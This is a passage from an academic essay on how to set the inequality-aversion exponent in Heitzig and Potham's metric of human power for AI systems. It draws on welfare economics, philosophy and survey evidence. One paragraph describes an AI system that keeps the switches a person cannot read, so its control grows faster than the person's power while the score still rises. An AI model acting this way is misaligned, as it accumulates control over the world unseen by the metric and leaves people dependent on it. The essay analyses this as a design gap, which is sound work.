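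They mention the alternative of also measuring groups' power to attain shared goals, and combining those figures instead. This would drop P0 in its present form, and the axioms would then have to settle how to weigh overlapping groups. They also acknowledge they have not studied how much people can influence one another's capabilities.

### Delay invariance and its rivals

Delay invariance plays the same role for power as the invariances behind the Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak forms play for income. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) derives the same three forms from monotonicity, anonymity, continuity, independence and invariance to a common scale. The ordinary transfer principle then allows every p up to 1. Heitzig and Potham start from nearly the same place but reach p below 0 because of P4.

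However, P5, read literally, never applies in their 2026 model. Every state of the world fulfils at least one of each person's possible goals, so at least one capability is always exactly 1, and one state's capabilities can never all equal another's multiplied by a common factor below 1. In the 2025 version, all of a person's goals could lie in the future, and a common factor could shrink every capability. The proof needs only the simpler premise that the ranking stays the same when everyone loses an equal number of bits, which we can assume directly. But actual delays will then sometimes change the ranking.

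For example, if one pair of people has 16 and 2 options and another pair has 4 each, the equal pair ranks higher at ξ = 1, with a harmonic mean of 4 against about 3.6. If one of each person's goals is already fulfilled, and a delay halves what every other goal contributes to X, the unequal pair has 8.5 and 1.5 effective options and the equal pair has 2.5 each. The harmonic means are then about 2.55 and 2.5, so the order reverses. People with more options lose a larger share of their power to the delay, because the fulfilled goal makes up less of it.

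P5 also assumes that the same factor applies to everyone, although the model allows each person a different discount rate. With ζ = 2, someone with γ = 0.99 loses about 0.29 bits from a ten-step delay, while someone with γ = 0.95 loses about 1.48 bits. Extending the invariance to such cases would be too demanding. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) reports that, under mild technical conditions and alongside the usual axioms, requiring invariance to separate shifts in each person's zero point leaves only the plain sum. Here, that means summing people's bits, which P4 excludes.

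A moral objection remains even if delays are equal for everyone. Under any fixed ξ, the system weighs a person with 2 options against one with 16 exactly as it weighs a person with 2,000 against one with 16,000. Someone who worries mainly about people with hardly any choice will want stronger aversion near the bottom. Fleurbaey and Zambrano make this case for income, and propose rankings that protect a larger fraction of income for poorer people. Applied to options, such a ranking violates delay invariance. The axiom is appealing if one sees a delay as only a change of scale, but it is less appealing if the delay takes people from two real choices to barely more than one.

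Fleurbaey and Zambrano also derive the Atkinson form without assuming invariance, though they still assume that the total score is a sum across people. They start with equal incomes and ask how much one person could lose if another's income rose without limit and the total score stayed constant. They require the ranking to protect a fixed fraction of that person's income, and another fixed fraction if two people gain without limit. Either requirement alone permits functions that oscillate around the Atkinson form, but together they leave only that form with ε above 1, which for power means ξ above 0. Choosing either fraction then fixes the parameter. For power, the first fraction is 2^(−1/ξ), so the judgment about how much to protect also sets ξ.

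### Adding and removing people

P4 concerns group size as well as unequal power. With a sum over people, it makes every newcomer with finite power lower P, as the office's fourth colleague did. Each person adds a penalty of X^(−ξ) to the sum, which for someone with 16 options is 1/16 at ξ = 1 and 1/256 at ξ = 2. As ξ approaches zero, everyone's penalty approaches 1, so P depends almost entirely on the number of people. At ξ = 0.01, doubling the options of everyone in the office raises P by 0.01, while hiring a fourth person with 16 options lowers it by about 0.41.

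Inequality measures usually follow a *replication principle* instead. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) illustrates it with incomes of 5 and 10, which should be as unequal as 5, 10, 5 and 10. A generalized mean used as a score also satisfies this principle, because two identical offices score the same as one. Duplicating an office lowers P by exactly one bit. Cousins also prefers averages for comparing populations, but an average fails P4. For example, adding someone with unlimited power raises the office's harmonic mean from 3.7 to about 4.9.

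Removing people is more troubling. If the trainee dies and drops out of the sum, P at ξ = 1 rises from 0.30 to 1.68. Averaging does not help, because the harmonic mean also rises, from 3.7 to 6.4. If the trainee stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.39, which is clearly the result a designer would want. Heitzig and Potham's fixed set of people has this effect, as long as it still includes people who have died. If the set also includes people not yet born, the result for births changes, because a birth then moves a child from about 0 bits to more and raises P. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when the approach covers very large settings.

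A designer who rejects P4 for these reasons can still keep ξ above 0. For a fixed group of at least three people, P0 to P3 and the condition on equal losses of bits again leave only the three forms. Adding P7 then selects the negative exponential without any claim about newcomers. P7 also means the same whether power is measured in options or in bits. To adopt it, the designer has to accept only that some losses are too large for an equally powerful person's gain to offset.

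## Moral reasons for equal power and the degree each supports

The axioms allow any ξ above 0, so the choice of a particular value has to rest on why people object to unequal power. Some reasons concern how little the weak can do, regardless of how much power the strong have. Others concern what the strong can do to the weak, and a larger ξ may be the wrong way to address those.

### Extra options are worth less to people who have many

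A second job offer usually benefits someone with one offer more than a fifty-first benefits someone with fifty. If so, adding up people's benefits already favors people with less power, even without a moral preference for equality. The exponent then describes how fast the benefit of extra options declines, a rate one could in principle measure.

In a simple model, the answer depends on how the values of a person's options are distributed. Suppose each option has a random value to the person, and they take the best one. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of X options is worth X/(X + 1) on average. This is about 1/X below 1 when X is large, so adding up benefits ranks distributions much as ξ = 1 does. If values follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, the average best value grows roughly like the logarithm of X, and adding up benefits amounts to adding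 up bits (ξ = 0). If the chance of exceeding a value v falls only as 1/v², the average best value grows like the square root of X, which corresponds to ξ = −0.5. Choosing a flat in a small town may resemble the first case, and choosing a business venture may resemble the last.

The exponent can vary even within one case. In the model with evenly spread values, ε is exactly 2X/(X + 1), so ξ is 0 for someone with one option, 0.33 with two and 0.88 with 16. Inequality aversion is then weakest among people with the fewest options, where those who worry about the nearly powerless would want it to be strongest.

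Researchers could also ask people about gambles. Suppose someone with 4 options can accept an even chance of ending up with either 2 or N. If their benefits follow the generalized mean, they should accept when N exceeds 6 at ε = 0, 8 at ε = 1 and about 11.7 at ε = 1.5. At ε = 2, which is ξ = 1, no N is large enough. Many people would probably accept if N were large enough, so this reason alone may not support ξ = 1. But their answers would reflect how they feel about risk as well as how much they value options.

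### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The parent can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would gain substantially more. Nagel thought helping the disabled child was more urgent. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates two explanations of this judgment. On the first, inequality is bad in itself. On the second, which he calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. He compares this to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

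The generalized means fit the Priority View well, because the weight X^(−ε) on a small gain depends only on the recipient's own level. But Parfit points out that the view needs a scale on which each extra unit benefits everyone about equally. As with the transfer principle, priority to the worse off then supports ξ above 0 if the unit is one bit, but only ξ above −1 if it is one option. If benefits follow the model with evenly spread values, the benefits alone already give ξ close to 1 for people with many options, and priority would raise it further.

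None of these reasons yields a specific degree of inequality aversion. According to Parfit, we have to use our judgment to decide how much priority to give under the Priority View. His examples suggest how imprecise that judgment is. He expects most people who care about both equality and total benefit to prefer a world with everyone at 150 to one with half the people at 101 and half at 200, which requires only ε above about 0.06. He then replaces 101 with N and suggests that the comparison becomes hard for N between about 120 and 150. A generalized mean ranks the two worlds equally at N = 120 if ε = 2, and at an N approaching 150 as ε goes to infinity. If these figures counted options, someone unsure over that whole range would be unsure about every ξ from 1 upwards.

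Parfit distinguishes between giving priority to people who are worse off now and giving it to people who are worse off over their whole lives. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at each moment and then combine the moments. In an appendix they describe the reverse order, which first summarizes each person's lifetime power and then combines people. If two colleagues take turns leading a team, their power is unequal every year under the first method. Under the second, there is almost no inequality between them, although the ups and downs within each life can still be penalized. The same ξ would therefore protect different people depending on the order. Heitzig and Potham chose the first method mainly for practical reasons, and observe that philosophers more often favor the second.

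### Enough power

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the moral concern is whether people have enough, and that inequality among those who do doesn't matter. Under Elizabeth Anderson's theory of *democratic equality*, having enough means having the capabilities needed to escape oppression and take part in society as equals, which people should have throughout their lives. This requires equal amounts of some capabilities, such as the vote, but only a certain level of most others. For example, citizens need to be able to read, but not to interpret difficult literary theory.

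No constant ξ reproduces a threshold. Suppose everyone needs 4 options. At ξ = 1, cutting one person from 4 options to 3 adds 0.083 to the sum of 1/X, while raising two others from 10 options to 20 subtracts 0.1. The sum falls, so the AI system would make the exchange. The formula also gives too much weight to differences above the threshold. A small gain counts 40,000 times as much for a person with 5 options as for a person with 1,000, although both have enough.

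A designer could instead give each person a penalty of

max(0, X^(−ξ) − T^(−ξ)),

where T is the threshold, and have the system minimize the total. Gains above T would then count for nothing and could not outweigh a loss below it. But the formula still needs a ξ, because someone has to decide whom to help first among those who lack enough. Minimizing the number of people below the threshold would avoid that choice, but at the cost of preferring to move one person from 3 options to 4 over moving another from 1 to 3. Any such threshold also violates two of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, since the score no longer rises with every gain and a common delay can push people below T.

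Anderson's version is even less like a count of options. A person could have thousands of options and no vote, and a goal-agnostic measure would count voting as just one more thing they cannot do. Correcting this would require a list of fundamental capabilities. Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid such a list because it is difficult to compile.

### Power over other people

Anderson and other relational egalitarians object mainly to some people standing above others. Niko Kolodny similarly argues that people have a claim against being made socially inferior. Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. The usual example is an enslaved person whose kind master may let them do many things but can stop them at any time.

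These complaints do not depend on how many options each person has. A landlord and a tenant might have equally many, but the landlord can evict the tenant. Conversely, Parfit describes a divided world in which two halves of humanity do not know about each other. If one half is at 100 and the other at 200, relational egalitarians have no complaint, because nobody stands above anybody else. Someone who gives priority to the worse off may still prefer everyone at 140, and will if they use the generalized mean with ε above about 1.17.

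A more practical worry is that people who have power over others will abuse it. How much inequality this rules out depends on how often abuse happens, how much harm it does and what checks exist. Suppose an AI system can raise the manager from 16 options to 32, but with probability q the manager will use the new power to cut the trainee from 2 options to 1. If the system minimizes the expected sum of X^(−ξ) across the two people, it will accept any q below 16^(−ξ), which is 25% at ξ = 0.5, about 6% at ξ = 1 and 0.4% at ξ = 2.

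Evidence about abuse therefore belongs in q and is not in itself a reason for a higher ξ. But a higher ξ can provide a margin for error when the system underestimates the risk. If the true risk is 6.5% and the system estimates 0.65%, it will go ahead at ξ = 1 but not at ξ = 2. If it estimates zero, it will go ahead at every ξ.

### Why a higher ξ does not restrain the most powerful

The score rises whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any, even if the person who gains is already the most powerful. If the manager's options rise from 16 to a million while the analyst and the trainee keep their 4 and 2, the score P rises by 0.12 bits at ξ = 1, 0.018 at ξ = 2 and 0.0025 at ξ = 3. Raising ξ makes this increase smaller but never turns it into a decrease, and even under maximin the score stays the same.

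In 2025, Heitzig and Potham justified the transfer principle by saying they did not want the system to concentrate power in the hands of a few. The principle counts against concentration that comes at other people's expense, but this manager's share of the office's options has grown from 73% to almost 100% without the manager taking anything from anyone.

The manager has gained and nobody is worse off, so someone who cares only about declining benefits, priority or sufficiency can accept this result. Someone who cares about domination or abuse would first need to know what the manager can now do to the others.

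The same gap affects the AI system's own position. Heitzig and Potham describe a system that opens a series of boxes for one person. Each box contains switches that control separate aspects of the world, and the person can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The system hands over the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person cannot use would only delay the next box. The person's power rises with every box, but the system's control over the world rises faster. Changing ξ does not help, because there is only one person and the formula does not include the system's power. In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem if people are gaining power too. On Pettit's view it clearly could be a problem, because the person would depend on the system not using its switches against them.

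### Whether measured power already includes domination

This objection has a good reply. A person's measured power depends on what other people are likely to do, so if the manager could and would obstruct the trainee, the trainee's score is already lower. The condition that nobody else's power falls would then rule out most of the troubling cases.

The reply works only as far as the measure reflects the threat. Suppose the manager and an employee each have 16 options. The AI system could give the manager control of the budget, which would double the manager's options to 32 and let the manager dismiss the employee at will. After a dismissal, the employee could attain only one of their 16 goals.

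The measure averages over the goals that the manager might have. If the manager would dismiss the employee under 1% of them, the employee attains 15 of their goals with probability 0.99 and the last one with certainty. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, this gives

X = 1 + 15 × 0.99² ≈ 15.7.

The employee has lost 0.03 of their 4 bits, although their whole position now depends on the manager's goodwill. The manager has gained a full bit, so the new arrangement scores higher at every ξ up to about 37.

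The measure does better if the employee already has little power. If they had only two options and dismissal would leave them with one, the system would reject the arrangement when ξ is above about 1.8. But a higher ξ helps here because the employee has few options, not because the manager has power over them.

Domination can also lower the employee's X through fear. If caution reduces their probability of attaining each of eight goals to 0.5, their X falls to 10 even without any risk of dismissal. The system would then reject the arrangement for ξ above about 0.7. This is probably the strongest part of the reply, since people who depend on someone's favor often do change their behavior, and the system's model of human behavior can include that. But it doesn't cover an employee who trusts a kind manager and carries on as before.

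The result also depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the designer lists each of the manager's goals twice, once with the employee dismissed and once with the employee kept on. The manager would then dismiss the employee under half of the goals, and the employee's X would fall to 4.75. The same legal right in the same office lowers the employee's X by 0.03 bits under the original list and by 1.75 bits under this one.

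One could assume the worst instead of averaging. When Heitzig and Potham model how people plan in the 2025 paper, they already suppose that people expect the AI system to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gives the system a reason to make binding commitments. They do not apply the assumption to other people's actions or to the final estimate of anyone's power. If they did, the employee would have only one option under the new arrangement, and the system would reject that arrangement at every positive ξ. A rule that allowed dismissal only for serious misconduct would restore most of the employee's power, as Pettit would want.

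Almost anyone could do terrible harm to a neighbor, so assuming the literal worst case would leave everybody with hardly any power. The designer would therefore have to exclude actions that laws or other people's oversight effectively prevent, and would need good evidence about which checks work.

### Penalties for concentration

Another approach keeps the measure of individual power and adds a penalty for unequal distributions. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. Applied to options, it gives 0.57 for the office and 0.84 after the assistant's first project raises the manager to 64 options. But three people with one option each get the same index as three people with 1,000 each, so a designer would have to combine it with some measure of how much power people have and choose how much weight the index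 gets.

A Gini penalty does this in one formula:

score = mean − λ × (half the average gap between two people).

The average runs over all pairs, including each person paired with themselves. At λ = 1 this is the earlier Gini-based score, which still rises when the most powerful person gains. Such a gain lowers the score only if λ exceeds n/(n − 1), where n is the number of people. In a large population, gains to anyone in the most powerful fraction (1 − 1/λ)/2 of people then lower the score. That fraction is about 4.5% at λ = 1.1 and 25% at λ = 2. The designer therefore has to decide whose gains should lower the score, which may be easier to discuss publicly than an exponent.

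With power measured in bits, the office scores 1.00 at λ = 2, and the first project lowers this to 0.78. So the system would reject the project even if it cost nothing. But cutting the manager from 4 bits to 2 would raise the score to 1.22, although nobody would gain any options. Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. He directs it at people who think inequality is bad in itself, and notes that they can still judge such a change worse overall. A system that maximized this score would rank the change as better overall, and might try to bring it about.

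People who worry about domination have a partial answer, because the trainee may be safer when the manager has less power. But that answer works only if the options the manager lost gave the manager some power over the trainee. The Gini penalty applies equally if the manager only loses access to a film library, and it would apply even to people in the two halves of Parfit's divided world, who cannot affect each other. A better-targeted penalty would measure how much each person could reduce every other person's power, but that again requires deciding which threats to include.

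Limiting the concentration of power may be safer than penalizing it. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI system assisting someone could use their metric as a constraint instead of maximizing it. Similarly, a system could rank actions by P but refuse any that raised the most powerful person's share above a set level. It would then have no incentive to take power away from the manager when nobody else benefits. Parfit describes a similar position, on which the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down.

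Such a limit can also leave the weak with less power than they would otherwise have. If a project gave the trainee a third option and raised the manager from 16 options to 64, the manager's share would rise from 73% to 90%. A system with a limit of 80% would refuse the project, so the trainee would still have only two options.

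## Setting the number by trade-offs one would refuse

None of the moral reasons for equal power implies a particular value of ξ, so a designer may prefer to start with a trade-off that the AI system should never make and solve for the values of ξ that rule it out.

### The last binary choice

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 2 options, or 1 bit. An action would leave Ana with one option but give Ben any number of options, however large. The system prefers the outcome with the lower sum of X^(−ξ), where X is each person's number of options. At ξ = 1, the sum before the action is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. After the action, Ana alone would contribute 1 and Ben would add a small positive amount, so the sum would exceed 1 and the system rejects the action. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in 2025 to protect a "last binary choice" in this way.

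In 2026, Heitzig and Potham extended the result to k beneficiaries who start with 1 bit each. Together these people contribute k · 2^(−ξ) to the sum, and even unlimited gains cannot remove more than that. Ana's loss adds 1 − 2^(−ξ). No gains can make up for it if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

If k is any larger, some finite gain is enough to outweigh Ana's loss. Ruling out the trade for k beneficiaries therefore requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for one person, 2 for three, 3 for seven and about 10 for a thousand. If ξ is below 1, a large enough gain to even one person outweighs Ana's loss, so the 2025 value is the lowest at which the argument works.

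At ξ = 1, the loss of Ana's last choice can be outweighed once two other people benefit. Raising each of them from 2 options to just over 4 is enough. With three others, just over 3 options each is enough, and with a hundred, about 2.02.

If Ben starts with no choice, no value of ξ protects Ana. Swapping their positions leaves the score unchanged, because the score doesn't depend on who has which options. The action therefore raises the score as soon as Ben ends up with more than 2 options.

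Someone who picks ξ = 1 because having no choice at all is uniquely bad also gives the same protection to people with many options. Only ratios between people's options matter, so at ξ = 1 no gain for one person with 1,024 options can make up for cutting another such person to 512.

The argument also assumes that Ana's loss is certain. If it is only a risk, a system with ξ = 1 will raise Ben from 2 options to 4 whenever the risk is below 50%, and from 2 to 200 whenever it is below 99%.

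### How many people the protection holds off

Ana is safer if the beneficiaries already have more power, because each of them then contributes less to the sum. If they start with b bits each, the condition becomes

k ≤ (2^ξ − 1) · 2^(ξ(b−1)).

The table gives the largest number of beneficiaries whose unlimited gains cannot outweigh Ana's last choice. The last column gives the ξ needed to keep unlimited gains to roughly everyone alive from outweighing it.

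| Options per beneficiary | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 bit) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 32.9 |
| 4 (2 bits) | 2 | 12 | 56 | 16.5 |
| 16 (4 bits) | 8 | 192 | 3,584 | 8.2 |
| 1,024 (10 bits) | 512 | 786,432 | 940 million | 3.3 |
| about a million (20 bits) | 524,288 | more than everyone alive | more than everyone alive | 1.7 |

This pattern is partly what an egalitarian would want. People with 2 options also have serious claims, and it is not obvious that one person's last choice should block a great improvement for a thousand of them. Even moderate values of ξ strongly protect that choice from being outweighed by gains to people who already have a great deal.

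But the lower rows assume that all the beneficiaries are well off. Suppose 1% of the 8.2 billion have 2 options and the rest have 1,024. Refusing a trade-off that benefits the 82 million people with 2 options already takes a ξ of about 26, so 3.3 is no longer enough. The results also depend on the list of goals. If a finer list gives the well-off people 20 bits instead of 10 and leaves Ana's count unchanged, the required ξ drops from 3.3 to 1.7.

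### Minimal individual rights

Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea of *minimal individual rights*, citing Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996).

The idea goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1970 proposed a very weak condition for having a right. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) restates it as requiring that the person be decisive between at least two outcomes. This means that if the person prefers either one, society must not choose the other while the preferred one is available. Sen meant the two outcomes to differ only in something in the person's private life, such as whether they read a certain book.

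One bit resembles such a right because a single pair of outcomes is a binary choice, but the formula protects that choice less strongly. In Suzumura's (2007) statement of Sen's condition, in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, people get their way within their protected sphere whatever others may think. Under the formula, Ana keeps her choice only until enough other people have enough to gain.

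The formula also does not represent a private sphere. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) distinguish undisputed private matters, such as whether to wear a blue or a red shirt, from matters like smoking in a public space. For smoking, society must first decide whether the smoker or the non-smoker holds the right. If the two people are otherwise equally powerful, giving either of them the decision produces the same distribution of power, so every ξ ranks the two arrangements equally.

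Heitzig and Potham's metric is closer to a measure of freedom than of rights. Pattanaik and Xu point out that warlords may be free to kill people although nobody has a duty to let them. They also discuss the right not to be arrested without a proper warrant, which protects its holder without giving them the power to do anything in particular. An arrest changes a measure of attainable goals only through its effects, so a lawful and an unlawful arrest with the same consequences reduce the person's measured power by the same number of bits. Pattanaik and Suzumura avoid this problem by evaluating outcomes together with the procedure that produces them. They model rights as a *game form*, a set of rules that states what each person may do and what follows from each combination of actions.

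Weights have an advantage over absolute rights because they always produce an answer. Sen proved that his condition can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences, and Suzumura describes later work finding that rights can also conflict with one another unless society assigns them carefully. An AI system with an absolute ban on removing last choices would have no permitted action if preserving Ana's last choice required one action and preserving Ben's required the opposite. Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that using their metric as a constraint might leave the system with no feasible policy.

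A designer could combine the two by banning the removal of last choices wherever the system can comply, and using the score for everything else. The ban would protect Ana against any number of beneficiaries, so ξ could be set using ordinary trade-offs and would not have to reach 33 to protect her.

### A leaky bucket for power

In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment in which you carry money from rich people to poor people in a leaky bucket. Instead of refusing a particular trade-off, you decide how much could leak before you would rather leave the money where it was. Researchers have since used versions of this question in surveys, but you can also use it to examine your own judgment.

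For power, the bucket might carry options. If the recipient has half as many options as the giver, a small fraction of an option counts 2^(1+ξ) times as much for the recipient, so the transfer is worthwhile if more than 1/2^(1+ξ) of it arrives. At ξ = 1 that is one quarter, so up to three quarters may leak. Someone who would accept a leak of up to half has in effect chosen ξ = 0, and someone who would accept up to 90% has chosen about 2.3.

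The answer depends on the unit, as it did for the transfer principle. If the transfer is measured in bits, the factor is only 2^ξ, so at ξ = 1 at most half may leak from the bucket. Someone who would accept a leak of up to half is therefore choosing ξ = 0 if they are thinking about options, but ξ = 1 if they are thinking about bits.

Okun's question also tests whether a constant ξ fits someone's judgment. At ξ = 1, just over 98% of an option taken from the manager with 16 options may leak before it reaches the trainee with 2. If one person has 1,024 times as many options as the other, only one part in a million needs to arrive. Someone might well accept a leak of at most 75% when one person has twice as many options as the other, and at most 90% between the manager and the trainee. The first answer implies ξ = 1 and the second about 0.11.

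Heitzig and Potham give exchange rates in the opposite direction, for losses to the weak that benefit the strong. At ξ = 1 and with large numbers of options, taking one option from a person with k requires giving at least two to another person with k, or at least five to someone with 2k. The required gain rises steeply when people have few options. Cutting someone from 4 options to 3 takes 16 extra options for a person with 8 to offset, and no gain for a person with 6 can offset cutting someone from 3 options to 2. A designer who finds the five-to-one rate reasonable may not have noticed that the same ξ rules out the trade entirely in this last case.

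### One large loss against many small gains

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon argued that we should rescue Jones no matter how many people are watching. Hart uses the name Pure Aggregation for a view that only adds up everyone's interests. This view implies that Jones should wait if there are enough viewers, and that he should also wait if rescuing him would instead give enough people a fleeting itch.

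Every finite ξ also adds up gains and losses, but with unequal weights. At ξ = 1, 137 people each going from 16 options to 17 outweighs the loss of Ana's last choice. At ξ = 2 it takes 1,682 such people, and at ξ = 3 about 21,600. The case of Jones may not carry over directly, because it is mainly about pain, which a measure of power leaves out. But anyone who thinks Ana should never lose her last choice so that others can have a seventeenth option, however many others there are, has to reject every finite ξ.

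Leximin would give that result, but it also rejects trade-offs that many people would accept. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, and that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Always helping the person with the most at stake conflicts with the first judgment, and adding up everyone's claims conflicts with the second.

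Since the number of people alive is finite, a high ξ can match both judgments in practice. At ξ = 7.9, Ana's last choice outweighs a seventeenth option for all 8.2 billion people but is outweighed by about 250 people each going from 2 options to 3. But a high ξ also gives tiny losses great weight. At the same ξ, cutting Ana from 2 effective options to 1.9 would outweigh unlimited gains for more than six million people with 16 options each.

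Setting ξ = 33, the value that protects Ana against everyone else when they have 2 options each, gives absurd results. If Ana's chance of attaining each of her two goals fell from 100% to 98%, that loss would outweigh raising everyone else on Earth from 4 options to any number. The problem exists in a milder form at ξ = 1, where cutting Ana to 1.9 options outweighs any gain, however large, for 26 people with 1,000 options each. The same ξ can therefore seem too low when many people gain a little at Ana's expense, and too high when her loss is slight.

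Voorhoeve's solution, called *Aggregate Relevant Claims*, changes the rule for adding claims instead of the weights. It is a form of *limited aggregation*, in which a claim counts only if it is close enough in size to the claim it competes with. To apply this to power, let the size of a person's claim be the amount by which the decision changes their X^(−ξ), with ξ = 1. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest claim on the other side. Ana's claim to her last choice is 0.5. Gaining a seventeenth option is a claim of about 0.004, which is too small to count against hers, however many people have one. Going from 2 options to 3 is a claim of about 0.17, which is large enough to count, and four such claims together outweigh hers.

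This fits both judgments, but it makes the ranking unstable. Suppose one action would raise 100 people from 20 options to 100, and another would raise 12 people from 2 options to 4. The claims are 0.04 and 0.25 each. Since 0.04 is more than a tenth of 0.25, all of them count, and the first action wins by 4 to 3. Now add Ana, who keeps her last choice only under the first action, and Ben, who keeps his only under the second. Their claims are 0.5 each and should cancel out. But the claims of 0.04 are now less than a tenth of Ben's, so they stop counting, and the second action wins by 3.5 to 0.5.

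Mann, who defends this kind of theory, reports in *The relevance view* that the philosopher Patrick Tomlin has argued that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. Horton (2021) adds in *Partial aggregation in ethics* that theories which only say what is permissible, given the competing claims, have trouble ranking alternatives. That is a serious drawback for an AI system that chooses among many actions by their scores.

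### Combining refused and accepted trades

A refused trade gives only a lower bound on ξ, so setting an upper bound takes a trade that one would accept. Suppose a designer would refuse to take Ana's last choice for any benefit to one other person with 2 options, but would take it to raise ten such people from 2 options to 1,024. The refusal requires ξ to be at least 1, and the acceptance requires it to be below about 3.46. Over that range, the leak the designer should tolerate in a transfer from one person to another with half as much power rises from 75% to about 95%.

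Such a range can be enough for a particular decision. In the choice between the assistant's two projects, for example, every value between 1 and 3.46 favors the analyst and the trainee. If the designer also refuses to take away Ana's last choice to give everyone alive a seventeenth option, ξ must be at least about 7.9, and no value satisfies all three judgments. The designer then has to give up one of them or use a different formula.

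Judgments about huge populations are a weak basis for the lower bound, because few people have a clear sense of the difference between a million beneficiaries and a billion. That difference changes the required ξ by about 10 if each beneficiary has 2 options, and by about 1 if each has 1,024.

People may also be judging what a choice is about instead of how many choices someone has. Ana's last bit could be the choice between staying in an abusive home and leaving it, or between two films on a long flight. A designer might refuse to trade away the first for anything but readily give up the second. Both are 1 bit in a measure that weights all goals equally, so no value of ξ can distinguish them. Giving more weight to the goals in the first choice would distinguish them, but the designer's refusal would then be evidence about those weights as well as about ξ.

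## What surveys and experiments show about people's aversion to inequality

A designer whose own judgments conflict can look at how other people judge. Economists have asked students and the public to make such judgments since the 1970s, mostly about income and health. An ε estimated from answers about income can be converted to a ξ for power, using ξ = ε − 1, only if people would treat attainable goals as they treat money. This is a large assumption, because an income ε combines concern for equality with the fact that an extra euro benefits a rich person less than a poor one, and the value of extra options may decline at a different rate.

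### Whether people accept the transfer principle

Amiel and Cowell tested the transfer principle by asking 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel to compare two policies for an imaginary country (reported in Schokkaert and Tarroux, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, 2021). One policy gave five people incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the other gave them 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. The second differs only by a transfer of one unit from the middle person to the second-poorest, so it ranks higher under every ε above 0. Only 47% of the students agreed with the principle in numerical cases like this one, and 33% when they read it in words.

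Nearly everyone approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest, so these students were not simply indifferent to the poor. The smaller transfer leaves the poorest person where they were and moves the next-poorest further ahead, and some students apparently minded the wider gap between the two. For someone who judges this way, the ranking of a transfer between two people depends on a third person. They therefore reject Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom, and no value of ε describes their view.

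Just over half of the students (54%) agreed that the country is better off when one person's income rises and nobody's falls. Most of the objections were to gains near the top. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that the students thought the poor would suffer from falling further behind. The same objection to gains in power would express the worry about domination, which no value of ξ can capture. It may therefore deserve more weight for power than it gets in studies of income.

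The objection to gains at the top was rarer in experiments with real payments. In one by Traub and colleagues (2009), reported by Schokkaert and Tarroux, students at the University of Hannover ranked 12 income distributions for other people. They favored distributions in which someone gained and nobody lost in 82.5% of the relevant comparisons, but followed the transfer principle in only 61.6%. On average, they ranked incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 above five equal incomes of 30, although the total is the same.

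Heitzig and Potham assume a more demanding principle than the one these students saw. If the incomes 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 were bits, the transfer would take 64 options from the middle person and give 16 to the second-weakest. People who saw the options written out would probably approve of the transfer less often.

### Leaky buckets and wage scales

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to groups of students in Australia and Israel. *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007) reports the students' median ε as between 0.1 and 0.2, which would put ξ between −0.9 and −0.8. A person with these values would accept losing at most 7–13% of a transfer to someone with half as much, and at most 19–34% of a transfer from the manager with 16 options to the trainee with 2.

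Heitzig and Potham (2025) cite this work for the kinds of formula economists use, but its estimates are far from the ξ = 1 that they use. Amiel and colleagues also found that a formula based on the Gini coefficient generally fitted people's answers better than formulas with constant inequality aversion. This agrees with the evidence that many people take everyone else into account when they compare two people.

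The estimates may be too low. Seidl (2003) objects in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets* that the design did not let the students perceive inequality as either the Gini or the Atkinson measure defines it, and forced them to act as if they liked inequality. A bucket question also draws attention to waste, which might make any transfer look bad.

Pirttilä and Uusitalo tested how the question affects people's answers by asking the same people two different questions. They wrote to a random sample of 3,000 Finns aged 18 to 75, of whom 45% replied. One question proposed a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to benefit people with less than €800. Each respondent saw one of four versions, which differed in how much of every €100 taxed would reach the poorer group. The other asked which of two wage scales was better, one close to Finland's actual wages or one with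 a higher average and wider gaps.

| ε that the version tests | Amount arriving from €100 | In favor of the transfer | Prefer the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6% | 71.7% |
| 1 | €25 | 28.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5% | 58.2% |

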